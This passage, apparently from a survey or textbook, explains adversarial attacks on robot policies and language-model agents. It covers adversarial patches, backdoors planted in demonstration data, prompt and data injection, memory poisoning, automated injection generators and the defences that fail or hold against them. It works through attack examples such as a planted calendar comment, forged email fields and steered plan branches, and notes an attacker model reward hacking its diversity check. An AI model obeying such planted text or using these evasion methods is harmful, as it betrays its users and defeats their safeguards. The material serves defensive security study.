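Even a random pattern harmed FastWAM considerably, so some of the damage probably came from the unfamiliar square in the scene. The designed pattern did much more damage, including to policies whose internals the attacker had never seen. FastWAM uses a fixed camera and another on the robot's wrist, but the wrist camera offered little protection because it saw the same square.

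The position of the square determined which part of the task failed. When Liu and colleagues moved it elsewhere on the table, success rates were between 50% and 91%. When they put it under the second object in two-object tasks, the robots completed only seven of 300 attempts. In 90% of the failures, the robots had already handled the first object correctly. The printed patterns also disrupted a physical robot, but the paper gives no success rates for that test.

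Li and colleagues compared attacks on three other models. With one type of patch present, OpenVLA failed every simulated task, SpatialVLA failed 55% and π0-fast failed 25%. These figures include failures that would have happened anyway. A physical arm running π0-fast failed 42.5% of tasks with the patch present. In the same experiments, robots with a planted backdoor failed 40% of ordinary tasks without their trigger. If the arm in the patch test was about as unreliable without the patch, the patch had almost no effect on it.

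*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) proposes retraining the part of the model that processes images so that it represents clean and attacked images similarly. This resembles the earlier penalty on large changes in a policy's behaviour.

### Backdoors in robot demonstrations

Most of these robots learn from demonstrations, so an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any rewards. Li and colleagues altered 4% of the demonstrations by adding an object to the scene and a phrase to the instruction, then replacing the recorded movements with those of a different task. When the object and phrase later appeared together, the models carried out the attacker's whole sequence in an average of 58% of simulated attempts, and in 50% of attempts on the physical arm.

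Some attacks transferred from simulation much better than others. A simpler backdoor, which makes the gripper open, worked more than 90% of the time on π0-fast in simulation but only 20% on the physical arm.

The trigger can be an ordinary object. *BadVLA* (2025) used a red mug and a red stick in simulation. Its attack success rates were mostly above 95%, with little effect on normal tasks. *FlowHijack* (2026) used scene details such as an open drawer or an upside-down cup, both in simulation and on a physical robot arm. Extra cameras would not help here, since they would all correctly show the open drawer.

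The defences that Li and colleagues tried worked poorly. Adding noise to the images made no difference to the backdoor in OpenVLA. Asking a language model to look for suspicious instructions lowered the backdoor's success rate from 75% to 55%. A protective prompt lowered it to zero, but also stopped the robot from doing its normal tasks.

### Safety controllers and hard limits

A run-time safety controller checks each action before the machine takes it. For example, it might stop a car from driving too fast to brake within the clear distance ahead. This blocks a plan that would drive the car into an obstacle the sensors detect. But if a false LiDAR reading hides the obstacle and the controller uses the same LiDAR, it will calculate that the road is clear and approve the action. The controller needs data that the attacker has not altered, such as readings from a separate radar.

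A hard limit, such as a maximum speed, can work even when every reading of the surroundings is false. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs 20 metres to stop from 60 km/h needs about five from 30 km/h. A lower speed limit leaves more time to notice an attack and makes a collision less severe, but it slows every journey.

Neither measure checks whether a permitted action serves the right purpose. In one of Li and colleagues' backdoor tests, the robot arm put food in a rubbish bin when it saw the trigger. It could do this with movements that were all slow, gentle and within its normal range. Similarly, a drone's controller might guarantee a soft landing without ensuring that the drone lands on the right roof.

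Stopping is not always safe either. A controller that brakes for every reported obstacle would also brake for a phantom wall, perhaps in fast traffic. Sato and colleagues suggest that the car could instead slow down when its software detects a flooding attack, which should be possible because their flooding attacks leave an unusual random scatter of points.

A frozen policy ignores rewards in use, but an attacker can still influence later versions if the developer retrains on data from the fleet. Suppose an attacker repeatedly makes cars brake at one junction for an obstacle that isn't there. The recordings then show cars braking on an empty road, and a model trained to imitate them may learn to brake there without any attack. If the developer scores the recordings to produce rewards, false observations can corrupt the rewards too. This method is slower than a direct attack, and the developer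 may catch it before retraining, for instance by comparing the recordings with those from vehicles that passed the junction when there was no attack.

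## Why can text in a web page, tool result or memory take over a language-model agent?

Text can take over a language-model agent because the model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one sequence. Training makes the model likely to follow the user's instructions rather than others in the sequence, but does not guarantee it.

The agent's software assembles this sequence each time it calls the model. It usually starts with the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools, then adds the user's request and whatever the agent has done and read so far. Markers show where each part begins. The model uses the whole sequence to compute probabilities for what to write next. The output may be an answer or a tool call, a short piece of text that makes the software do something, such as send an email. In the agent loop, the sequence is the observation and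 the tool call is the action.

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. For example, a program can send a database a fixed command with a blank in it and supply a customer's name separately, so the database never runs the name as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. Developers can't solve this by training a model to ignore all outside instructions, because an agent has to let a tool's documentation change its behaviour, as *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out.

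Prompt injection is an observation attack that can give an agent a new goal, which the agent may then pursue over many steps with its own tools. A pixel perturbation usually just pushes a policy towards one of a few actions, and the attacker has to calculate it from the model or a stand-in. To inject a prompt, the attacker needs no access to the model, only a place to write text that the agent will read, such as a product review. Injected text also has no natural equivalent of the limit ε on a perturbation's size, because a whole new paragraph on a web page is normal.

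### From a planted sentence to a wrong tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a library's opening hours and add a Saturday visit to the calendar. Anyone can comment on the library's page, and a prankster has written a comment telling assistants to name the event "Bring a banana".

1. The agent calls its browsing tool with the library's address.
2. The tool returns the text of the page, including the opening time of 10 a.m. and the comment. The software adds all of it to the sequence, after a marker for tool results.
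3. The model works out what to write next. The user's request makes a title like "Library visit" likely. The comment makes "Bring a banana" more likely than it would otherwise be, because the model has learned from many examples to comply with requests worded like this.
4. The model writes a tool call that creates an event at 10 a.m. on Saturday with the prankster's title.
5. The calendar accepts the call, which is valid and comes from an authorised agent.

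Nobody broke into the agent, the calendar or the library's website. The user may not notice the mistake if the agent reports only that it has added the visit. The harm is trivial because the tool can only create events, but the same mistake by an agent that makes payments could send money to the wrong account.

### False data with no instruction

An attacker can also mislead an agent without planting an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, divide what an agent reads into trusted data, which its tools generate, and untrusted data, which outsiders can write. In an email, the sender's address is trusted and the body is untrusted. Let I be the instructions, T the trusted data, U the untrusted data and A the attacker's text, which is always part of the untrusted data. The two attacks then look like this:

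instruction injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I + A, T, U)

data injection: model(I, T, U + A) ≈ model(I, T + A, U)

In the first case, the model follows the attacker's text as an instruction. In the second, it keeps working on the user's task but treats the attacker's text as reliable data. For example, the body of an attacker's email may contain text formatted like the start of another email, with a colleague's address as the sender. The mail program treats it all as one email, but the model may treat it as two and act on the second because it appears to come from the colleague.

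Ordinary programs prevent such forgeries by escaping, or marking punctuation in untrusted text so that it can't end a field. Escaping works on software that applies exact rules, but a language model only estimates where one field ends and the next begins, so it can misread even escaped punctuation. Across six models, Choi and colleagues' forgeries succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time in JSON, a common data format, and 33.3% to 100% of the time in web-page data.

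Existing defences do little against data injection, because they are meant to stop a model from treating data as instructions. When Choi and colleagues tested agents with such defences, instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and data injection up to 50%. They also made commercial web agents click on items an attacker chose, and made coding agents run commands from a comment that seemed to come from a project's maintainer. The attacker must know how the agent lays out its data, but Choi and colleagues argue that attackers can find this out.

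False data can mislead an agent even without a forged layout. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) describes an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent may identify the sender correctly and still not know whether the approval is real.

### Notes that outlast the task

Many agents save notes for later sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets the agent to save a false note, which affects later, unrelated tasks. Suppose the prankster had instead written in the comment that this user likes every event entered an hour early, and the agent had saved this as a preference. A week later, the user asks the agent to enter a dentist's appointment at 10 a.m. The agent retrieves the note and enters 9 a.m.

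By then the library's page is no longer in the sequence. The false preference now comes from the agent's own memory, and the model may be more likely to act on it than on a stranger's comment. The note keeps causing errors after the attacker has lost access, as a false reward does in an online learner's experience memory. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so deleting it ends the attack unless the agent has copied the error elsewhere.

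Memory can also help an agent resist false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents were more vulnerable to requests outside their remit when they had no history with the user to compare those requests with. But the two researchers warn that an attacker who can shape the early part of that history could make later requests look normal.

### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates vary widely, partly because researchers test different attackers and count success differently. Three studies from 2026 show the range.

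*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. Each of the competition's 41 scenarios placed an agent partway through an ordinary task, and the attacker could write part of one email, file, web page or similar source. To succeed, the attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, give a final answer that didn't reveal the action.

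*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 40 long command-line tasks, such as repairing and installing software, with prepared instructions hidden in places such as file names, settings files and program output. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks whose goals are close to what the user asked for.

| Test | Attacker | What the rate measures | Success rate |
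|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 464 people competing for prizes | Successes per attempt, in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models | 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model |
| Command-line tasks | Prepared texts | Share of 41,824 runs on 19 models in which the planted text influenced the agent | 3.2% to 41.9%, with an average of 19.6% |
| Goals close to the task | Texts written in advance by a language model | Share of tasks in which at least one of three attacks succeeded | 36.7% for one model trained to resist injection |

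The prepared texts' higher success rate doesn't show that they are a stronger attack than the human competitors' attempts. The command-line tests included small and old models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and did not require the agent to hide what it had done. The competition's rates also count every exploratory attempt as a failure. But the competitors could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call to aim for, which a real attacker often wouldn't. Each attack in the competition had to work within a single turn, so the competition did not measure memory poisoning.

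Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust model in the competition and resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 main scenarios. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability. Newer models have since replaced those in the study, and according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had repeated the competition several times by August 2026.

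Successful attacks often worked on other models too. The 44 collected attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a much less robust model, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, which presents the conversation as a simulation with a control panel, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a robust model and use it on an agent they have never tested.

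Gong and colleagues' results suggest that common tests miss many failures, and that a low attack success rate on them may mean only that a model resists attacks unrelated to its task. A typical test attack tries to make an assistant drop its task and print a fixed word. Gong and colleagues tried attacks with goals related to the task, such as making an assistant announce a workshop for 11 a.m. instead of 10 a.m. while leaving the rest of the announcement intact. For all seven models, these attacks succeeded more often than those with fixed, unrelated goals. Attacks on the largest Meta-SecAlign model, which its developers trained to resist injection, succeeded in 3.2% of tasks when the goal was unrelated, 18.4% when it was related and harmful, and 36.7% when it was to produce a wrong answer.

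Developers also publish their own tests in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports that attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without additional safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5.

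Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026), the one exception to the improvement was that the model became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste in. Pasted text arrives inside the user's message, so the markers don't show the model that someone else wrote it.

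These results show rapid progress, but a score of zero doesn't prove that an agent is immune. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what the agent will encounter, a score of zero would be consistent with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of all scenarios. Results from different developers are also hard to compare. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covers only known attacks that arrive through connectors, which link the agent to outside services.

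### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can send a thousand emails needs only one of them to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. At 0.5%, the lowest rate in the competition, it is 39% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. To keep it below 5% over 1,000 attempts, a developer would have to reduce the success rate per attempt to about one in 20,000.

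Real attempts are not independent, and this often helps the defender. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. They succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates for ten and 100 would have been 38% and 99%.

The rate probably rises more slowly because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time on half of all tasks and never on the other half, so the average is 1%. After 100 attempts on each task, the attacker will have succeeded on 87% of the vulnerable tasks, but on only 43% of all tasks.

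Attackers who learn from their failures can succeed more often than these calculations suggest. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests, fixed attacks on an email assistant succeeded less than 1% of the time, while an automated attacker that kept revising the context of its emails succeeded 96.7% of the time. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. A company can slow such attackers by limiting how many messages a stranger can send and by hiding how the agent responded.

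### Could any agent be immune?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed policy can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and on what authority it flows. They apply the same five criteria to an agent's actions.

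An attacker can give a false answer to any of these questions that would make the action appropriate if it were true. The refund email, for example, falsely claims that the head of department has approved the payment. An agent that accepts such claims will pay out on false ones, and an agent that rejects them will refuse refunds that the head did approve. Even an agent that answers all five questions correctly still has to judge whether the action serves the user. An email might urge it to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday, which would be a good reason unless an attacker made it up.

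The agent is in the same position as in the two-state world, where it couldn't tell the states apart. The argument depends on similar assumptions: the attacker can write anything an honest sender could, the agent can't check a claim before acting on it, and the agent's job sometimes requires it to act on such claims.

The best reply is to change the second assumption. The agent could look up the approval in the company's expense system, which the sender of the email can't alter, or it could ask the user. Many claims leave no record, though, and people who receive constant requests for confirmation may stop reading them. Checking may still be well worth the trouble for important actions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also call for better ways to verify context, so their position is less pessimistic than their paper's title.

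The argument also shows only that some attacks must succeed, not that many will or that they must do much harm. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, as The Decoder notes. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI advised developers in March 2026 to design systems so that a successful manipulation has limited effects. One way to do this is to separate the component that reads outside text from the one that can act.

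Some of the experiments that accompany the argument are weaker evidence than they appear. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed that the assistant had authority to reply. Two filters designed to detect prompt injection could hardly tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. But the filters received only the email, which doesn't show what the user had authorised. When the user had asked only for a summary, Llama 3.3 replied to 54.0% of the emails with the claim and 49.8% of those without it. The false claim therefore made only a small difference, and the model's main fault was a tendency to act without permission.

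### Training models to resist planted text

Developers can train a model on examples of conflicting instructions. In an instruction hierarchy, the examples teach the model to favour the developer's instructions over the user's, and the user's over any in outside text. SecAlign uses pairs of answers to the same input, and trains the model to prefer the answer that does the user's task over the one that follows an instruction planted in that input.

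These defenses do well against fixed attacks but poorly against attackers trained to defeat them. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) describes RL-Hammer, which uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, rewarding it when they work. RL-Hammer resembles the learned attackers that made simulated robots run backwards, and it reliably defeated both instruction hierarchy and SecAlign. A later system, *PISmith* (2026), succeeded against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign 87% of the time with one attempt and 100% of the time within ten, averaged over 13 benchmarks. With more varied training, its single-attempt rate rose to 99%.

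Other defences have had similar problems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypass published defences, and *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) notes that many defences looked effective at first but later proved fragile on other data and attacks. Warnings in the agent's instructions can help. Nguyen and colleagues used them to reduce the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3% on one set of cases, while separate filter models left it at about 44%. However, the warnings made some models worse at their ordinary tasks, and the tests used prepared attacks that did not adapt to them.

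Training against injections can also have unwanted effects. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, the SecAlign version of Llama replied to 88.2% of the emails that claimed authority, even though the user had asked only for a summary. The original model replied to 54.0%. In another test, the researchers asked both models to summarise emails and report anything suspicious. Neither model obeyed the planted instructions, but the original reported 89.8% of them and the SecAlign version only 54.6%. A model that has learned to disregard planted text may be less useful for warning people about it.

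More training examples don't necessarily make a model safer. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm used PISmith and RL-Hammer to attack Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on PISmith's attacks and another on RL-Hammer's, and tested both copies with three new attacks.

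Under the most successful of these attacks, the copy trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed in 11. The difference could be partly chance, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups the researchers tried. Both copies were trained, so the comparison doesn't show that the training was worse than no training.

According to the researchers, an automated attacker finds a trick that works and repeats it in different words, so the model learns to resist a few tricks very thoroughly. Both attack systems have checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks measure differences in wording. RL-Hammer learned to satisfy its check by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text, which is a small case of reward hacking. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most earlier systems aim for a high success rate and don't treat variety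 as an explicit goal.

The same researchers built a system called PIPETTE, which gives the attacker extra reward for using a technique it has not used before. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. After training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers that revised their text over about 250 attempts succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. The trained Qwen3-4B completed 65% of ordinary tasks, compared with 62% for the original, so it had not become safer by giving up whenever text looked suspicious.

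## Does adding evaluators, search or separated components make an agent safer?

An extra evaluator or search step makes an agent safer if the attacker can't influence it, but can make the agent less safe otherwise. Separating an agent's components is more dependable, because it removes paths from untrusted text to the agent's actions instead of adding another model to check them. But the agent can then usually complete fewer tasks, and an attacker can often still corrupt the content of an action the agent is allowed to take.

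### How an attack passes between components

A web agent may consist of several models, such as a captioner that describes the images on a page in words, a policy model that chooses the next action, and an evaluator that checks the result. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) represents such an agent as a graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow, or edge, runs from one component to another that uses its output. Each edge has a weight from 0 to 1 that measures adversarial influence, defined as the highest attack success rate that the data on that edge could cause if the attacker did not interfere with any later component.

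Suppose an attacker alters an image so that 80% of its captions contain instructions to pursue the attacker's goal. The edge from the captioner to the policy model then has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that always followed its captions would do what the attacker wanted 80% of the time. If the real policy model follows only half of the corrupted captions, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of its actions are adversarial, and the edge leaving it has a weight of 0.4. An evaluator might reduce the attack's influence further, but if it also reads the altered page, the attacker can influence the agent through the evaluator too.

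Wu and colleagues tested agents on 200 tasks on simulated shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. The attacker was an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller, who could change each pixel of one image by at most 16 out of 256 brightness steps. The image took up less than 5% of the page. The attacker might want the agent to report the wrong colour for a product, or to put the attacker's product in the shopping cart. Each test started on the page with the altered image, so the results don't measure how often an agent would come across one.

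The main agent combined GPT-4o with a captioner whose internals the attacker knew. The attacker's message appeared in 92% of the captions, but the attack succeeded in 31% of tasks, so about two-thirds of the corrupted captions did not make GPT-4o do what the attacker intended. Against GPT-4o without captions, an attack developed on stand-in models succeeded in 10% of tasks. Developers add captioners to improve an agent's performance, but this one also gave the attacker an easier target.

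### Evaluators and search

Wu and colleagues then added two components to the captioned agent, one at a time. An evaluator reviewed each finished attempt and either accepted it or wrote a criticism, which the policy model used in a second and final attempt. In the search agent, the policy model proposed several actions at each step, and a value function scored them to select one. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

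| Agent | Only the policy model attacked | Both components attacked | Only the added component attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added component | 31% | – | – |
| With an evaluator | 25% | 36% | 8% |
| With a value function | 26% | 38% | 8% |

The agent's first attempt did what the attacker wanted in 31% of tasks. The evaluator accepted that attempt in 18% of all tasks and rejected it in the other 13%. The second attempt did what the attacker wanted in another 7% of all tasks, which, added to the 18%, gives the total of 25%.

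When the attacker could also reach the evaluator, the evaluator accepted adversarial first attempts in 21% of tasks instead of 18%. It also rejected more harmless attempts, and in 6% of tasks its criticism steered the policy model towards the attacker's goal. Second attempts must have accounted for the remaining 15 percentage points of the 36%.

An attack on the evaluator alone worked the same way, by making it reject good work and request something else. Search has a similar weakness because it considers actions that the policy model rates as less likely to be right, and a corrupted value function can give one of them the highest score. A search agent relies on value estimates at every step, unlike the trained Dreamer agents, which chose their actions without them.

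The increases from 31% to 36% and 38% are only 10 and 14 tasks out of 200, so their exact size could be partly chance. But the pattern is the same for both components, and the edge weights show how the evaluator made things worse. The protected evaluator was also somewhat artificial, because the researchers gave it a correct caption while the policy model received a false one. In a real agent, the evaluator would normally read the same page as the policy model. To get the benefit, a developer would have to give the evaluator information from a source that the attacker can't alter.

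These success rates are weak evidence about current agents, because GPT-4o and the other models tested are old. The lasting finding is that any component that reads the attacked page can become a target, including one meant to catch attacks.

Attackers can also target a component added as a defence. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe each image independently and replace any caption that disagreed with its description. This reduced the success of the captioner attack to nearly zero. But an attack in an earlier test had corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's own image descriptions, so an attacker who targeted GPT-4o instead might still succeed up to 38% of the time. The check also needs an extra model call for every image, and 70% of the pages had more than ten images.

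### How much does the framework matter?

A framework is the software around a model that manages its plans, memory, tools and retries. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, in eight frameworks and tested each against 14 classes of attack over many turns of conversation. They counted a security break when, for example, the agent used a forbidden tool, obeyed someone who lacked the necessary authority, saved a corrupted goal, or gave a wrong answer because of the attack.

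The average break rate ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51 for AutoGPT. Frameworks did worse if they gave the agent more tools, allowed more retries, or separated planning, memory and tool permissions less clearly. But these features varied together, so the comparison can't show how much each one mattered.

The researchers also switched off individual features in two of the frameworks. Removing persistent memory reduced successful attacks through poisoned documents and manipulation of the agent's plans by up to 35%, which fits how memory poisoning works. Removing retries made the agent much less vulnerable to attacks that run up large bills.

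Relaxing one setting at a time raised the break rate for code-execution abuse from 0.22 to 0.49 and the rate for attacks through delegated tasks from 0.18 to 0.46. The rates for poisoned documents and manipulated plans changed by less than 0.10. A tighter budget or fewer permissions may therefore reduce some risks, but others seem to require changes to how the agent stores and uses information.

The exact figures are hard to trust. All the tasks came from 91 questions in one dataset, HotpotQA, so the results are weak evidence about agents that write software or make payments. The reported results are also inconsistent. The paper's exposure table classes all eight frameworks as breaking in at least 30% of runs under direct prompt injection, but its text gives an average below 20%.

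The table and text also disagree about authorisation confusion, in which the agent mistakes who may give it orders. The table puts only one framework at 30% or above. Even if that framework failed every time, the average over all eight could not exceed (1 + 7 × 0.3)/8 = 0.39, but the text reports 0.54. The study is reasonable evidence that frameworks matter, but it doesn't reliably show how much safer one is than another.

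### Planning before reading

Some designs limit what untrusted text can influence, whether or not it misleads the model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. In the strictest pattern, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. This makes it immune to text planted in those results, but unable to do most of what people want from an agent.

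A more flexible pattern is to plan first and read later. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. Before the agent opens the calendar, it commits to two steps:

1. Read today's calendar.
2. Email the result to the boss's address.

Text planted in a calendar event cannot add a third step or change the recipient, because the plan is already fixed. But it can change what the email says, so the boss may receive a false schedule. The guarantee covers which actions the agent takes and in what order, but not the information those actions use.

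Steps that look harmless can be dangerous with the wrong inputs. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that commits to using only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Planted text could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. The researchers suggest giving each file to a separate model that can answer only yes or no to a question, such as whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file can then cause a wrong answer about itself but cannot affect how the agent handles other files.

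Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss the loss of usefulness without measuring it. They expect an email assistant to lose little, because its steps rarely need to depend on what a stranger writes. An agent that has to choose each command based on the result of the last one would lose much more.

### Separating the reader from the actor

Privilege separation gives an agent's components different powers. In the dual-LLM pattern, a privileged model plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a letter, the privileged model receives only a label for it, such as "address 1". Ordinary software fills in the real address when it sends the message.

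Planted text cannot give the privileged model an instruction, but the quarantined model can still return the wrong address or a false summary. The pattern also suits few tasks. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that the privileged model cannot read the quarantined model's answers, so it cannot use them to decide what to do next.

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) measured how much each part of such a separation contributes, using 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single agent running GPT-5 mini. When the agent had to put information into a structured format before acting on it, 14.18% of the attacks still worked. When one agent read the text and another held the tools, only two attacks (0.31%) worked, and with both measures none did. Taking tools away from the agent that read the text was clearly the more important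 step, but attacks designed for the separated version might do better.

### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) combines planning, separation and data tracking. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside text. As the program runs, an interpreter labels each value with its origin and checks the labels against a security policy before each tool call. Suppose the program is about to email a private report to an address from the meeting notes, and an attacker has changed that address. The plan is still the one the user wanted, but a policy can block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

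CaMeL's creators argued from its design that it is secure, but did not formally prove it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two gaps. In one, a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that change, so the interpreter never labels the variable as secret, even though "yes" reveals that the balance is high. The other gap is in the software that restarts a blocked program. Whether a run was blocked can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal the rest.

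The policy checks also make CaMeL much less useful. Garby and colleagues report that the checks halved the share of banking tasks CaMeL completed in AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, messaging, travel and banking jobs. In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tested all four kinds of job with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An undefended agent completed 61.9% of tasks, and CaMeL completed 30.9%. A little of that loss arose because they cut CaMeL's maximum number of attempts from ten to three. They cite a completion rate of about 35% from the original CaMeL paper.

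CaMeL also needs more preparation, because developers must describe the format of every tool's output in advance. The planner needs these descriptions to write code that handles the output before seeing it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes this as a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

Labels are hard to track through a language model because any part of its input may affect its output. FIDES, the system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), gives the model's output the labels of everything in its input. This is safe but can be too cautious, since one untrusted email makes the whole output untrusted, even if the email didn't affect it. More selective tracking can miss inputs that did affect the output.

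*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) tested how well a FIDES-style tracker could identify which sources had influenced an action. The tracker's F1 score was 0.522, while the paper's own method scored 0.928. An F1 score of 1 means that a method finds every real influence and raises no false alarms. However, the paper also introduced the 400 test cases, and its method analyses a run only after it has finished, so it cannot block an action in time.

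Garby and colleagues built a language for agents in which labels follow every value, and used a proof checker to verify that untrusted data cannot influence a result without leaving a label on it. The proof covers every program written in the language, but does not rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes. Their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 banking runs and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off.

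A permitted flow of data can still carry an attacker's text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes another system that tracks permissions. The system's only recorded failure on the standard AgentDojo tasks came when a user asked for a particular hotel and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the planted recommendation. The benchmark counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained the rival hotel's name. That seems harsh, but the quotation could still mislead a user who trusted it.

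AgentDojo can also make defences look less useful than they are. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a task in which the planted text replaces the bill the agent has to pay, so no agent could complete the task under attack, however well it resisted the planted instruction.

### Choosing among permitted branches

Fixed plans are harder to use when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the agent has to respond to what appears there. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) has the planner write a plan with branches for every situation it expects, such as "if a cookie notice appears, close it". The resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Planted instructions cannot add a branch to the plan, but a false observation can still make the agent follow the wrong branch.

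Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues measured this weakness in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026). For example, a plan might have the agent open a download link if a page shows a warning that its software is out of date. An attacker who can edit the page can display that warning beside a malicious link, without giving the agent any instruction. Across 74 set-ups, such attacks succeeded 87.8% of the time against a CaMeL-type agent and 90.5% against an ordinary one. The fixed plan offered almost no protection because it already contained the harmful action.

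Zingrillo and colleagues then limited what each branch could do, for example which websites it could open. Attack success fell to 0%, and the agent kept 97% of its usefulness when it wasn't under attack. This loss is much smaller than CaMeL's on AgentDojo, although the tests differ. The planner must know the acceptable destinations in advance, which may be difficult when the user wants the agent to find a new one.

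### When to take tools away

An agent can also give up its dangerous tools when it first reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof-checking program to work out when this prevents leaks. The proofs compare the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection reveals only what an attacker could also learn from the imaginary one.

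Suppose a user lets an agent send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker gains nothing by writing an email that makes the agent send the calendar, because an honest request would have had the same result. But if the email makes the agent include a password-reset code, the agent is insecure, because no honest request would reveal the code.

Dongol proves that an agent with a fixed plan is secure in this sense if, as soon as it first reads untrusted text, it permanently loses every tool that an injection could use. If an agent reads an email and then a secret while it can still send messages, it can leak the secret. Even if it loses that ability just after reading the email, it can first leak something already in its memory.

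An agent that can't send messages after reading an email can't reply to that email. The proof doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, and an agent that refused to do anything would also count as secure.

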